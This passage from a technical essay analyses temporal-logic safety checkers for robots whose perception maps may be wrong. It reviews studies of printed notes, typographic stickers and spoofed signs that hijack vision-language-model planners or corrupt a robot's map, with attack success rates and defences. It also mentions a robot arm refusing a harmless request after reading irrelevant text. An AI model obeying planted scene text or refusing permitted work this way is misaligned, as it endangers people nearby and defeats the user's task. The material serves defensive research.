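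1. If ψ is an unnegated proposition p, then p is in P(i). Perception doesn't invent p, so p is in T(i).
2. If ψ is `¬p`, then p is not in P(i). If p were in T(i), perception would have missed it, which the first condition excludes. So p is not in T(i).
3. If ψ is `a ∧ b`, both parts hold on P and hence on T. If ψ is `a ∨ b`, at least one part holds on P, and the same part holds on T.
4. If ψ is `X a`, then a holds at moment i + 1 on P, and so on T, which has the same length. The weak next works the same way, or else moment i is the last one on both traces.
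5. If ψ is `a U b`, there is a moment j at which b holds on P, and a holds at every moment from i up to j. The same j works on T. `F a` and `G a` follow in the same way, as does "release", the operator that replaces a negated "until".

A negated compound formula would stop the induction, because "if `a` holds on P, then `a` holds on T" does not imply the same for `¬a`. Negation normal form contains no such formulas. Steps 3 to 5 work because every operator except negation is monotonic, which means that making the parts true at more moments cannot make the whole false. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* states this property. *A Sahlqvist-style Correspondence Theorem for Linear-time Temporal Logic* (2022) proves the corresponding lemma for formulas without negation in a related logic, and shows that the direction reverses for negative formulas.

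Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018) proved a closely related result in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*. They wanted sensible verdicts on recordings of systems that would have kept running after the recording ended. They find each proposition's sign by counting the negations above it in the formula, which avoids rewriting the formula. An even count makes the sign positive, and an odd count makes it negative. They then define when one trace is "more true" than another for a given formula. The two conditions above hold exactly when the true trace is "more true" than the perceived one.

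Their theorem carries over only definite verdicts, so a definite breach of Rule A in the room must appear as a definite breach on the map. The theorem doesn't help with Rule C, "whenever the alarm sounds, eventually be at the dock", because no finite recording can give a definite verdict on it. After the recording ends, the robot might still reach the dock or the alarm might sound again. The induction above covers Rule C because it assumes, as LTLf does, that nothing happens after the plan ends.

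The two conditions are sufficient but often stronger than necessary. If a bottle of acetone stays on its shelf all day, its missing "flammable" entry does not affect whether the robot satisfies Rule A. Timing also matters. If the map records the corridor's closure one moment late, perception has missed `closed(corridor)` for that moment, even though the entry is correct afterwards.

### What the three laboratory rules require

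| Rule | Negation normal form | Perception must not miss | Perception must not invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `G (¬on_plate(c) ∨ ¬flammable(c))` | `on_plate(c)`, `flammable(c)` | |
| B | `G (¬at(a) ∨ ¬closed(a))` | `at(a)`, `closed(a)` | |
| C | `G (¬alarm ∨ F at(dock))` | `alarm` | `at(dock)` |

Rule C has two signs because the implication in `alarm → F at(dock)` hides a negation.

Because the acetone is listed as water, the map misses `flammable(c)`, and Rule A holds on the map but fails in the room. The robot can also break the rule with a correctly listed bottle if the map misses `on_plate(c)`. For instance, the gripper might release the bottle onto the edge of the plate while the map puts it on the bench beside the plate.

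Under Rule B, a robot that misses `closed(store)` can drive into a closed store. An error in its position can cause the same violation, because the robot can be a metre inside the store while its map shows it in the corridor, even if it has recorded every closure correctly.

A false `at(dock)` can lead the robot to break Rule C in the room while satisfying it on the map. If the map records the robot as docked when it is in the corridor, the robot can stop there with the alarm still sounding, and everyone leaving the laboratory has to pass through that corridor.

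Swapping the labels on a bottle of water and a bottle of acetone causes both kinds of error at once. The map omits `flammable` for the acetone and wrongly includes it for the water. The error about the water doesn't break Rule A, because it only makes the robot refuse to heat the water, but the error about the acetone lets the robot heat the acetone.

Changing the vocabulary doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the designer requires a positive entry before the robot heats anything:

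`G (¬on_plate(c) ∨ nonflammable(c))`

`nonflammable(c)` now appears unnegated, so the dangerous error is a false entry. A bottle with a blank or unreadable label is no longer a hazard, because the rule forbids the robot from heating it without an entry. A false "water" label is still a hazard, because it leads the robot to add the entry the rule requires. The new rule therefore protects better against missing information but no better against deception, including typographic attacks.

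A designer can also use the signs to set a detector's thresholds. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) describes an earlier planner that uses thresholds set by the user to turn probabilities into definite labels. A proposition that perception must not miss should have a low threshold, so that a bottle with even a small chance of being flammable counts as flammable. The threshold for `at(dock)` should be high. According to the paper, thresholds make planning inefficient because they discard everything below them and treat everything above them as equally certain. Here the inefficiency comes from hazards that don't exist, which also create a safety problem.

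### Rules about objects that are not on the map

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long known that a formula can hold for an uninteresting reason. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, uses the formula "always, if p holds, then eventually q holds". If p never holds, the formula is true whatever happens to q, which the paper calls vacuous satisfaction. Rule C correctly holds in this way on every day without an alarm.

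A rule can wrongly hold vacuously when a hazard is missing from the map. Rule A stands for one formula per container on the map, so a container that the detector overlooked has no formula. Suppose the robot lifts a tray onto the hot plate, and the tray holds a beaker of water with a small vial of acetone hidden behind it. Every formula the checker has is satisfied. The induction needs the same formula for both traces, so the assumption must include that every container in the room is on the map. Equivalently, one can imagine a formula for the vial and count `on_plate(vial)` as a miss.

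RoboGuard's propositions are function calls, and its checker knows exactly which functions a plan calls, so no camera error can give `goto(ground_21)` the wrong truth value. A false map instead changes the formula that the second language model writes. A plan must satisfy every part of that formula, so satisfying it is enough if the formula contains every part of the one the model would have written from a correct map. In the run that Ravichandran and colleagues began with an empty map, the formula written from that map had no parts, so every plan satisfied it.

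A standard test for vacuity can also show which perceptual labels a plan's approval depends on, and so which to verify when there isn't time to verify them all. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that, when a formula is monotone in some part, checking it once with that part replaced by "true" and once by "false" is enough to test whether the part matters. For example, the part could be `flammable(bottle 1)` in a check of the plan to heat bottle 1. With "false" the plan satisfies Rule A, and with "true" it breaks the rule at the last step, so its approval depends on that label. A plan that carries the bottle to the bench and leaves it there passes both times.

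The one-sided result extends this to several doubtful entries at once. Each doubtful proposition is added to all the sets if the rule contains it negated, and removed from all the sets if the rule contains it unnegated. A plan that still passes will satisfy the rule in the room whether or not those entries are correct, provided the others meet the two conditions. The drawback is that a robot with doubts about every bottle will never heat anything.

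### Propositions that appear with both signs

If a proposition appears both negated and unnegated in a rule, perception must neither miss it when it is true nor report it when it is false. Bartocci and colleagues call the polarity of such a proposition mixed, and their theorem requires it to have the same truth values on the perceived trace as on the real one.

This can happen by accident. Rule B applies to every area, including the dock, so it contains `¬at(dock)`, while Rule C contains `at(dock)`. Each rule alone tolerates one kind of error in the robot's position, but together they tolerate none at the dock. If the laboratory never closes the dock, the designer can leave it out of Rule B, and then only inventions matter.

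The stricter and looser versions of Rule B differ in the same respect. In negation normal form, the looser one, which forbids only the act of entering a closed area, is

`G (at(a) ∨ N (¬at(a) ∨ ¬closed(a)))`

where `N` is the weak next, and `at(a)` has both signs. Suppose the store is closed, the robot starts in the corridor, and the map already places it in the store. At the next moment, it really enters. On the map the robot was in the store from the start and never entered a closed area, so the looser rule holds there, though the robot has just broken it in the room. The stricter version fails on the map at once, which is the safe result. The version that is closer to the English therefore needs better perception.

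Sometimes a proposition appears with both signs only because of how the rule is worded. "Either the robot is outside the store, or it is inside and the store is open" gives `¬at(store) ∨ (at(store) ∧ ¬closed(store))`, where `at(store)` appears both with and without negation. This is equivalent to `¬at(store) ∨ ¬closed(store)`, where it appears only negated. For first-order logic, a theorem by Lyndon guarantees that if making a proposition true in more cases can never make a formula false, the formula has an equivalent in which that proposition is never negated. *Positive and monotone fragments of FO and LTL* (2024) investigates this relationship on finite sequences, the kind of trace a robot's plan produces. For the short rules used in a laboratory, trying to simplify by hand is usually enough to tell whether the second sign can be removed.

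### Invented hazards and rules that conflict

An invented closure can never make Rule B hold falsely, but it can stop the robot from satisfying its other rules. A detector that reports a closure whenever in doubt may therefore be safer for Rule B and worse for the others. Suppose that the alarm is sounding, the robot is at the bench, and a misread sign has put `closed(corridor)` on the map for the rest of the run. The corridor is the only way from the bench to the dock.

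Rule C requires the robot to be at the dock later. To get there, it must pass through the corridor, and while it does, `at(corridor)` and `closed(corridor)` are both true, which breaks Rule B. If it stays at the bench, it satisfies Rule B, but Rule C ends in "owing". So no plan of any length satisfies both rules on this map, although driving to the dock would satisfy both in the room.

The one-sided result still stands, because it covers only rules that hold on the map, and Rule C does not hold there. But a robot that obeys Rule B and waits at the bench breaks Rule C in the room because of an error that Rule B tolerates. This failure at least appears in the log, unlike the heating of the mislabelled acetone.

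RoboGuard has no step for handling safety rules that conflict. When it rejects a plan, it falls back on the joint safety formula without testing whether any behaviour satisfies it. Its algorithm is based on an earlier method that handles many specifications with different priorities, but Ravichandran and colleagues reduced these to two, the proposed plan and the joint formula, so no safety rule takes priority over another. Bans on calling a function cannot conflict, since doing nothing satisfies them all. Conflicts can arise when rules require action, as evacuation rules do.

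A designer could rank the rules. If Rule C outranks Rule B, the robot drives into the corridor, which is right if the closure reading is false but could be disastrous if the corridor is full of smoke. If Rule B outranks Rule C, the robot waits in a laboratory with the alarm on. Logic can enforce either order, but the better choice depends on how likely the closure reading is to be false, and the map doesn't contain that probability. Lowering the detector's threshold to avoid misses makes the conflict more frequent.

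### One false reading and a lasting one

The duration of an error affects "always" and "eventually" rules differently. In the table, h stands for "a flammable container is on the hot plate" and d for "the robot is at the dock". In the room, a bottle of acetone is on the plate from moment 2, and the robot never reaches the dock.

| Labels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
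| h in the room | – | – | h | h | h | `G ¬h` broken |
| h on the map, one miss | – | – | – | h | h | `G ¬h` broken |
| h on the map, lasting miss | – | – | – | – | – | `G ¬h` holds |
| d in the room | – | – | – | – | – | `F d` fails |
| d on the map, one invention | – | – | d | – | – | `F d` holds |
| d on the map, lasting invention | – | – | d | d | d | `F d` holds |

A breach of an "always" rule stays hidden only if the robot's perception misses it the whole time. One correct reading reveals it, though by then the acetone is already on the heat. One invented reading at any moment is enough to satisfy an "eventually" rule on the map, and later correct readings don't undo it. The reverse holds for false alarms, where a single invented h permanently violates `G ¬h` on the map.

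Rule C combines both operators and behaves a little better than plain `F d`. If the map wrongly records the robot at the dock for one moment, then back in the corridor with the alarm still sounding, the automaton goes from "owing" to "clear" and back to "owing". But if the robot stops at that moment, or the alarm falls silent just afterwards, the automaton stays "clear" even though the robot has not reached the dock.

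A monitor can confirm that an "eventually" rule was satisfied, even if some readings are false, by requiring enough readings of the event. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, analyse monitors that receive readings over an unreliable channel. They prove that if at most l readings are corrupt, then seeing an event k + l times shows that it happened at least k times. For example, if at most two readings are corrupt, three readings of `at(dock)` prove that the robot was there at least once. Tumova and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, with no fixed limit on their number, the guarantee must also be probabilistic.

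For an "always" rule, counting gives much less. Ferguson and colleagues show that when up to l readings may be wrong, a record with no occurrence of the event still allows up to l real ones. If two readings may be wrong in a log that never shows acetone on the hot plate, acetone could still have been there at two moments. Collecting more readings doesn't change that, because either error could fall on any moment.

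Such a limit suits a flickering sensor, but a false label makes every reading of the bottle wrong, so no small l is correct. The map can also make a brief error last. If the robot reads a label once and stores the answer, the map keeps that value from then on, and the checker copies it into every predicted step of the plan. A tenth of a second of glare on the bottle can therefore produce the lasting miss in the table, unless something makes the robot look again.

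## How scene text and spoofed signs corrupt labels, locations and hazards

Scene text can keep a robot's map wrong for as long as the text stays up, and an attacker needs only a sheet of paper to display it. Even when the map is correct, text can affect a robot if the planner treats the words as an instruction.

### Signs obeyed as orders and signs believed as facts

Suppose a note on the laboratory bench tells robots to put every bottle on the hot plate, and the planner complies. The map still lists bottle 2 as acetone, so the checker applies Rule A to correct labels and rejects the plan. If instead a bottle of acetone has a false "water" label, the planner still does what the user asked, but the checker applies Rule A to a false map.

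An order changes which run occurs, but the perceived labelling can still always match the true one. A false sign that the robot believes makes the two labellings differ. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish the integrity of instructions from the integrity of facts, and add that false facts may be harder to notice because a forged object position contains no suspicious command for a filter to find.

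| Text in the laboratory | What it changes | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| A note tells robots to put every bottle on the hot plate | The plan | Rejects it, because the map still lists acetone |
| A note tells robots to leave every bottle in the corridor | The plan | Accepts it, because no rule forbids it |
| A bottle of acetone has a "water" label | The map, which omits `flammable` | Accepts a plan to heat the bottle |
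| The open store has a "closed" sign | The map, which adds `closed(store)` | Rejects every plan that enters the store |

A sign works as a fact if it changes the record that the checker uses, and as an order if it changes the robot's plan without changing that record, regardless of its grammar. "No entry" is phrased as an order, but a robot that responds by recording `closed(store)` has treated it as a fact, which is usually what the designer wants. "The bench is out of service" is phrased as a statement, but it works as an order if the planner reads it in a camera image and changes its plan without adding anything to the map.

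The distinction is clearest when a person sets the rules in advance. In RoboGuard, a second language model writes the rules from the map, so it could treat words from a sign as an instruction and change the rules themselves.

### Notes that change the plan

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured how often planners follow written orders. They photographed a real workspace with a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets. Each photograph included a printed note. They gave each photograph to a vision-language model with a command to put a fruit in the blue basket, and the model returned a plan. They tested 20 hostile notes and one harmless one with three table arrangements, three wordings of the command and three models, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 5,670 trials.

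Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the hostile notes most often, in 29.4% of trials. GPT-4o did so almost as often (27.0%), but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 5.0%. The harmless note never had any effect. The arm did not move in any trial, so these are rates of bad plans only.

The averages combine notes that always failed with notes that usually worked. Generic labels, such as one naming a default basket, never changed a plan. Notes written as if from an operator, the control system or a safety procedure succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. The attack success rate on Gemini rose from 21.3% with the shortest command to 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, partly because a note could then be worded as a replacement for the rule.

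In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and deferred to it. Qwen usually refused when it mentioned a note. It explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the 1,710 failed attacks on it, about 345 trials, and complied in only 90. These counts don't support the claims by Samarakoon and colleagues that Qwen's low compliance rate was due to inattention and that it complied whenever it mentioned a note.

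They also tested three defences. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | The model should also ignore useful signs |
| Ask the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan follows the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | An extra model call for every plan |
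| Cover all text in the image before the model receives it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The robot cannot read any label |

None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task did not require the robot to read. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences may do harm where the robot must read, for example with warehouse shelves or medication labels.

A rule checker has an advantage over all three because, if its map is correct, it rejects any plan that breaks a rule, whatever changed the plan. But written orders can still make the robot do anything the rules allow. Putting a banana in the red basket breaks no safety rule, so the checker would accept most of the bad plans in this experiment unless the designer had also written the sorting rule as a formula.

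One note in the experiment falsely said that the blue basket was disabled. This attack succeeded in 89% of trials on GPT-4o and 82% on Gemini, but only 3% on Qwen. GPT-4o's explanation treated the claim as a fact that made the task impossible. These planners had no stored map, so the claim could only affect the plan. On a robot that records the state of its equipment, the same note could put `disabled(blue)` on the map, and a rule against using disabled equipment would block the correct plan.

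Printed instructions also work on moving robots. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) drove a small ground vehicle through an office, a single-floor building and an outdoor road area, with a vision-language model choosing each move from camera images. Printed text steered the output in 80% to 98% of tests, depending on which of six models they used. They counted a success whenever a target word from the text appeared in the model's output. This is a better measure on the vehicle, where the model was supposed to reply with one of six commands such as "stop", than in their simulated question-answering tests, where a reply that mentioned the sign in order to dismiss it could count as a success. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the success rate fell to between 5% and 36% at five metres.

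Obeying an order to stop breaks no ban, so Rules A and B don't protect against one. If the alarm is sounding, Rule C rejects a plan that ends in the corridor, because the robot is obliged to reach the dock. But if the planner keeps rereading the sign and returning the same rejected plan, the robot stays where it is until a person or a fallback controller takes over.

### A sticker that overwrote a detector's label

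The clearest evidence of scene text corrupting a map comes from a simulation. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot finds a named object and carries it to a named piece of furniture. The standard HomeRobot software finds and names objects with a detector called DETIC. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that printed words don't influence DETIC, so an attack using them would fail on the standard robot. They therefore added CLIP, a model that many open-vocabulary robots use to recognize objects.

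CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and scores their similarity. It learned to do this from 400 million images with accompanying text, and a photograph of the written word "cup" can score highly against the phrase "cup" even when it shows no cup. In the modified robot, DETIC still outlines each object, and CLIP compares the image inside the outline with the name of the object the robot is looking for. If the best score is above 0.28, CLIP's label replaces DETIC's.

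Iranmanesh and Liu chose the threshold by measuring scores without any attack. The correct object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. They describe 0.28 as the only workable threshold, but any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.28 would separate these scores equally well. They expect a sticker with the correct object's name on it to score in the same range as the object itself, so no threshold would separate the two.

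The label then goes into a 3D map of five-centimetre cubes. The planner reads the map at every step but never rechecks its entries.

Most of the benchmark was unusable for the test because the robot usually failed without any attack. Of 1,199 episodes, it never found the object in 860, failed to pick it up in 159 and failed to reach the destination in 121. It finished only 10, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu kept these 59 episodes so that they could attribute any change in what the robot picked up to the sticker. In each, they placed one sticker with the target object's name where the robot would come across it before the object.

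The robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of the 59 episodes (67.8%). In 7 of the 10 episodes it had originally finished, it delivered the wrong item to the destination. In 33 of the other 49, it carried the wrong item there but failed to put it down, the same step it had failed at before the attack. In the remaining 19 episodes, the sticker never scored above the threshold, and the robot behaved as it had without the sticker.

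In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough and doesn't model contact, so a sticker is as easy to lift as a cup. A real gripper might fail to lift a paper sticker. The other three cases are more worrying. The robot picked up a knife that stood in front of the sticker, and the outline around the knife included some of the text.

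In all 40 cases, the robot went to the position stored in its map. In several, it had labelled the sticker early, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then returned to pick it up. The false label therefore lasted while the text was out of view. This is the kind of lasting error that hides a breach of an "always" rule. The sticker was back in view when the robot reached for it, but nothing made the robot classify it again.

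Iranmanesh and Liu suggest running the classifier again just before each grasp, but they didn't test this. A second run would help if the first label came from an unlucky angle. If the sticker is still in view, though, the same classifier would probably give the same answer, so the second check would need different evidence, such as the object's shape. They also suggest requiring agreement from several viewpoints, which has the same weakness, and flagging any image that contains printed text.

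The robot had no safety rules. Suppose it had been given the rule `G ¬(holding(c) ∧ knife(c))`, which forbids it to carry a knife, and a checker that read its map. Once CLIP had relabelled the knife as the target object, the map would no longer contain `knife(c)`. The checker would then report no violation for the rest of the episode, even while the robot carried the knife through the house.

The 67.8% figure covers about 5% of the benchmark's episodes, on a robot that its developers had changed to make the attack possible. It shows that one misread image can lead to a wrong delivery, but it isn't an estimate of how often household robots would fail. The weakness in CLIP itself is better established. Iranmanesh and Liu also fooled EmbCLIP, a navigation system that uses CLIP by design, and they cite a benchmark called SCAM, in which text in the image reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language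 models by an average of 26 percentage points. The drop ranged from about 3 to 66 points across models. Researchers have made image encoders less sensitive to text, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### A label that would fool a person too

A person would recognise the sticker on the table as a sticker, but would take the clear liquid in a bottle labelled "water" for water, even if a student had refilled the bottle with acetone. The robot's map can be wrong about the bottle even if the robot sees, reads and infers as well as that person.

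Better vision doesn't help here, because a model that reads the label more accurately is more likely to record "water". The tracking number doesn't help either, because a refilled bottle keeps its number and the database still lists the old contents.

The guarantee depends on what is in the bottle, so it can fail even when a careful person would have believed the label. Whether a careful person would have made the same mistake may be a fair standard for deciding whom to blame after a fire, but it doesn't make the guarantee hold. A person may also catch an error that a robot relying on the label would miss, because they remember who refilled the bottle or notice that it feels too light. A litre of acetone weighs about 790 grams and a litre of water about a kilogram, so a robot arm that can weigh what it lifts and estimate the volume has some evidence independent of the label.

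How often this happens depends on how staff refill bottles, which tests of a vision model can't measure. The stickers and notes in the experiments were visibly out of place, so their success rates don't apply to a false label that looks ordinary.

### False locations

Rules B and C depend on where the robot is. A proposition such as `at(store)` combines a position, perhaps from a laser scanner, with the name of the region there, perhaps from a door sign. If someone swaps two door signs, a robot that names rooms by reading them can locate itself to the centimetre and still record the corridor as the dock on every visit.

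None of the scene-text studies described here tested a false room sign or a false marker, a printed square pattern that some robots use to work out their position. The printed text in Ling and colleagues' study influenced the vehicle's next move but not its record of where it was. The danger of a swapped sign for laboratory robots is therefore an inference from how their maps work.

There is more work on positioning and road maps, mostly about vehicles. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that false GPS signals can corrupt a vehicle's position and that false laser returns can impair its detection of obstacles. It warns that high-level checks on meaning can miss these errors, which can then lead to unsafe actions. A rule checker that reads positions from the map can miss the same errors. Most indoor robots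 don't navigate by GPS, so the laser attacks are more relevant to a laboratory.

The most detailed experiment also involves self-driving cars, some of which build a map of lane dividers and road boundaries from camera images as they drive. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking changes to a road, such as shadows and wet patches, that make this map wrong. The changes contain no text. Their method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator to find realistic versions of a recorded street scene that keep the same road layout but change the mapping model's output. It requires full access to the model.

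MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of road-boundary detections when used to hide boundaries, and added an average of 1.88 false boundaries per scene when used to invent them. A simple route planner that used the corrupted maps left the road in up to 52% of cases and stopped without reason in 33%. Filters that remove pixel-level tampering recovered at most 36% of the detections MIRAGE suppressed, compared with 54% to 81% of those lost to an ordinary pixel attack. In a small test on a closed road, the researchers copied the main outlines of some patterns in chalk, and the mapping model made errors of the predicted kind.

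The same kinds of failure occurred in unaltered driving footage, so some of these errors can occur without an attacker. The results are from camera-based road maps and don't carry over to an indoor robot that maps walls with a laser scanner. They show that a map can lose real boundaries and gain false ones while every image looks normal to a person. For a rule against leaving the road, a lost boundary is the dangerous error, since a false one mostly causes needless stops.

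### Genuine warnings and false ones

Text in a scene can be hostile, but some of it is there to prevent accidents. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners based on vision-language models can tell useful text, such as a notice that the microwave is out of use, from misleading text. The study put both kinds into images for seven models, in image-editing tasks and in household tasks for a simulated robot.

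Most models could read the text but did not use it well. GPT-5 recognized the words but left most of them out of its plans, so it ignored both warnings and attacks. Gemini and Claude followed text more often, including misleading text. In the household tasks, most models were more likely to follow misleading text than useful text.

Chang and colleagues also ran demonstrations with a real robot arm using GPT-4o. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, not knowing about a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. The unprotected arm went ahead. In another, a nearby piece of artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the arm raised a safety alert and refused a harmless request. In edited photographs of streets, an unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign but turned right because of a billboard. These are single cases without failure rates, but they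 show the planner both missing real hazards and responding to irrelevant text.

Text can also make a real hazard seem absent. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone's model had to choose a rooftop without people or obstacles. The unprotected model chose an occupied roof with a sign that read "Safe to land", although the people were visible in the image. If a robot's map stored the sign's claim, landing there would break a rule against landing on occupied roofs, but a check against the map would find no violation.

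A false hazard can also cause damage if a rule requires the robot to act on it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) used false kitchen notices in a simulated household, including one that labelled a mug and an egg as contaminated and instructed the robots to break them. The researchers added the text directly to a language model's list of observations, so no camera had to read it, and they therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound. They report that the injected text led the robots to take harmful actions and complete less of their own work. When one prompt controlled several robots, text in one robot's observations could also affect the others.

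A kitchen robot might have the rule `G (contaminated(c) → F discarded(c))`, which requires it to eventually throw away any contaminated item. If a false notice puts `contaminated(mug)` on its map, the checker rejects every plan that leaves the mug on its shelf and accepts one that throws it away. The rule also holds in the real kitchen, because throwing away a clean mug doesn't violate it, so the formal check contributes to the loss instead of preventing it. Losing a mug hardly matters, but the same kind of rule could apply to medicine or to the only sample from an experiment.

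The simplest response is to discard all text, but this also removes useful text. Chang and colleagues tested a filter that treats any instruction or warning in an image as an attack and removes it. They tested it on an image-editing program, not a robot, and the useful text consisted of copyright notices and requests not to edit the picture. Without the filter, GPT-4o followed simple misleading text in 7.8% of cases and useful text in 55.9%; with the filter, both figures were zero.

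Covering all text would have stopped every attack in the sorting experiment, but in the laboratory it would also hide the word "acetone" on a correctly labelled bottle. The map would then omit `flammable` for that bottle, and the checker would accept a plan to heat it unless Rule A required a positive entry such as `nonflammable(c)`.

Chang and colleagues propose using three model calls. The first transcribes any text in the scene, the second decides whether it is a genuine constraint or a distraction, and the third writes the plan. Averaged over the image-editing and household tasks, this cut the success rate of misleading text to 2.46%, and most models still followed more than 95% of useful text. The exception, DeepSeek, ignored every notice not to edit an image.

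The method handles orders and irrelevant text better than false facts. A "closed" sign on an open corridor looks like a valid constraint, and its wording doesn't show that it is out of date or forged. A "water" label isn't an instruction, so the second call has little to judge. When the second call accepts a piece of text, the planner in the third call drops the user's instruction and follows the text alone, so a forged warning that passes the test determines the whole plan.

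A designer could instead let text add hazards to the map but never remove them. The robot would accept "flammable" from any label but would not treat "water" as evidence of safety. This errs on the side of safety for Rules A and B, and it would also have kept the drone off the occupied roof. The drawback is that anyone with a marker pen could stop the robot, including an attacker who wants it stuck during an alarm. Liu and colleagues describe research on this kind of attack, in which safety triggers make a robot repeatedly refuse or halt.

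### How much of this anyone has tested with a checker

Liu and colleagues surveyed 58 attacks and 61 defences from work up to 15 August 2026. Only 4 of the attacks and 8 of the defences deal with the robot's world state, which in the survey includes object relations, free space, position and feedback from the robot's own joints. By comparison, 29 attacks target cameras and other sensors, and another 10 attacks and 5 defences concern signs, labels and other physical text. Liu and colleagues caution that the counts measure research attention and not the size of the risk.

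Counting eight defences may overstate the protection available. The survey's discussion of world-state defences includes RoboGuard, RoboSafe and SafeGate, which use the recorded state to judge a plan but do little to establish that the state is true. Liu and colleagues say that researchers more often use the state to make safety decisions than study how an attacker could corrupt it. False labels also fit the survey's categories badly. Liu and colleagues put text under physical signs when the robot reads it correctly but gives it too much authority, and under world state when the structured data is forged. A false label on a bottle belongs in both categories, because the robot reads it correctly and then records the false information as data.

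None of the experiments with notes, stickers and signs put a temporal-logic checker between the planner and the robot. Samarakoon and colleagues used a planner and photographs, Iranmanesh and Liu used a robot without safety rules, and the RoboGuard experiments tested a checker but did not tamper with its map. None of these studies measured how often a false label in a real room gets past the detector, into the map and into a plan that a user requested.

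## Perception contracts and error rates as assumptions

An engineer who wants a real-world guarantee has to state how wrong the robot's map may be. One way is a perception contract, which bounds how far perception's output may differ from the truth in a given set of environments. For a robot that measures its distance to a wall, the contract might be that, in normal lighting, the reported distance is within five centimetres of the true one. An engineer can test this with a tape measure and use it in a proof without analysing the neural network that estimates the distance.

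### A bound on what perception may report

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, apply the idea to aircraft and drones that steer by camera. Let x be the true state of the system, such as its position and speed, and let e be the environment, meaning conditions such as lighting. Perception turns both into a report, o(x, e). A contract C gives, for each state x, a set C(x) of acceptable reports. It has to meet two requirements for a set of states X and a set of allowed environments E:

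1. Conformance: for every state x in X and every environment e in E, the report o(x, e) is in C(x).
2. Correctness: the system stays safe even if, at every step, the controller receives an arbitrary report from C(x).

If a contract meets both requirements and X contains every state the real system can reach, then the real system is safe in every environment in E.

The proof is by induction on t. Let S(t) be the set of states the system could be in at moment t if each of its reports could be any member of C(x). The real system starts in S(0). If it is in S(t) at moment t, its real report is in C(x) by conformance, so its next state is in S(t + 1). The real system is therefore in S(t) at every moment t, and by correctness every state in S(t) is safe.

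Li and colleagues say that a very rough overestimate of X is enough to start with, and that one can then use the contract to prove a much tighter bound. This is their answer to why the argument looks circular, since X has to contain the reachable states before anyone has worked out what they are.

Loosening a contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. Perception always conforms to a contract that accepts every report, but a controller that may receive any report can do almost anything, so correctness fails. A narrow contract makes the safety proof easy, but real perception will often violate it.

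A perception contract bounds the report that perception can give for a known true value, but a working robot has only the report and must infer the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore use an inverse contract, which takes a report and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. They trained a neural network to produce this set as an ellipsoid and penalized large ellipsoids, because a set of all possible values would always contain the true one but be useless.

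Sun and colleagues tested it on a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad by a printed square marker. The ellipsoid failed to contain the pad's true position in under 0.2% of test cases. A controller that took the whole ellipsoid into account landed the quadcopter safely, and a controller that didn't use the ellipsoid failed. The 0.2% applies to the conditions in which they collected their data, which did not include a second marker that somebody had put on the floor.

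### An aircraft that lands by camera

The main case study by Li and colleagues is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The images were also simulated, but the perception code was the same as in the real system. The aircraft counted as safe if it stayed within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

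The environment varied only in the intensity of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of a spotlight that stood in for the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. To build a contract, the researchers sampled states and environments, recorded the reports, and fitted a ball around the typical report for each state, aiming to contain 90% of the reports.

A standard inequality gives the number of samples:

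n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

ε is the tolerated gap between the measured share and the actual one, and δ is the chance that the gap exceeds ε. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, n is about 34,500, which they rounded up to 40,000. The inequality applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but they fitted the contract to the same samples, so the stated confidence is somewhat optimistic.

Their algorithm then computes every state the aircraft could reach under the contract. If any of those states is outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the environments in which perception error is large, and fits a new contract. It stops when a contract proves safety or when it finds conditions in which the aircraft is certain to leave the boxes.

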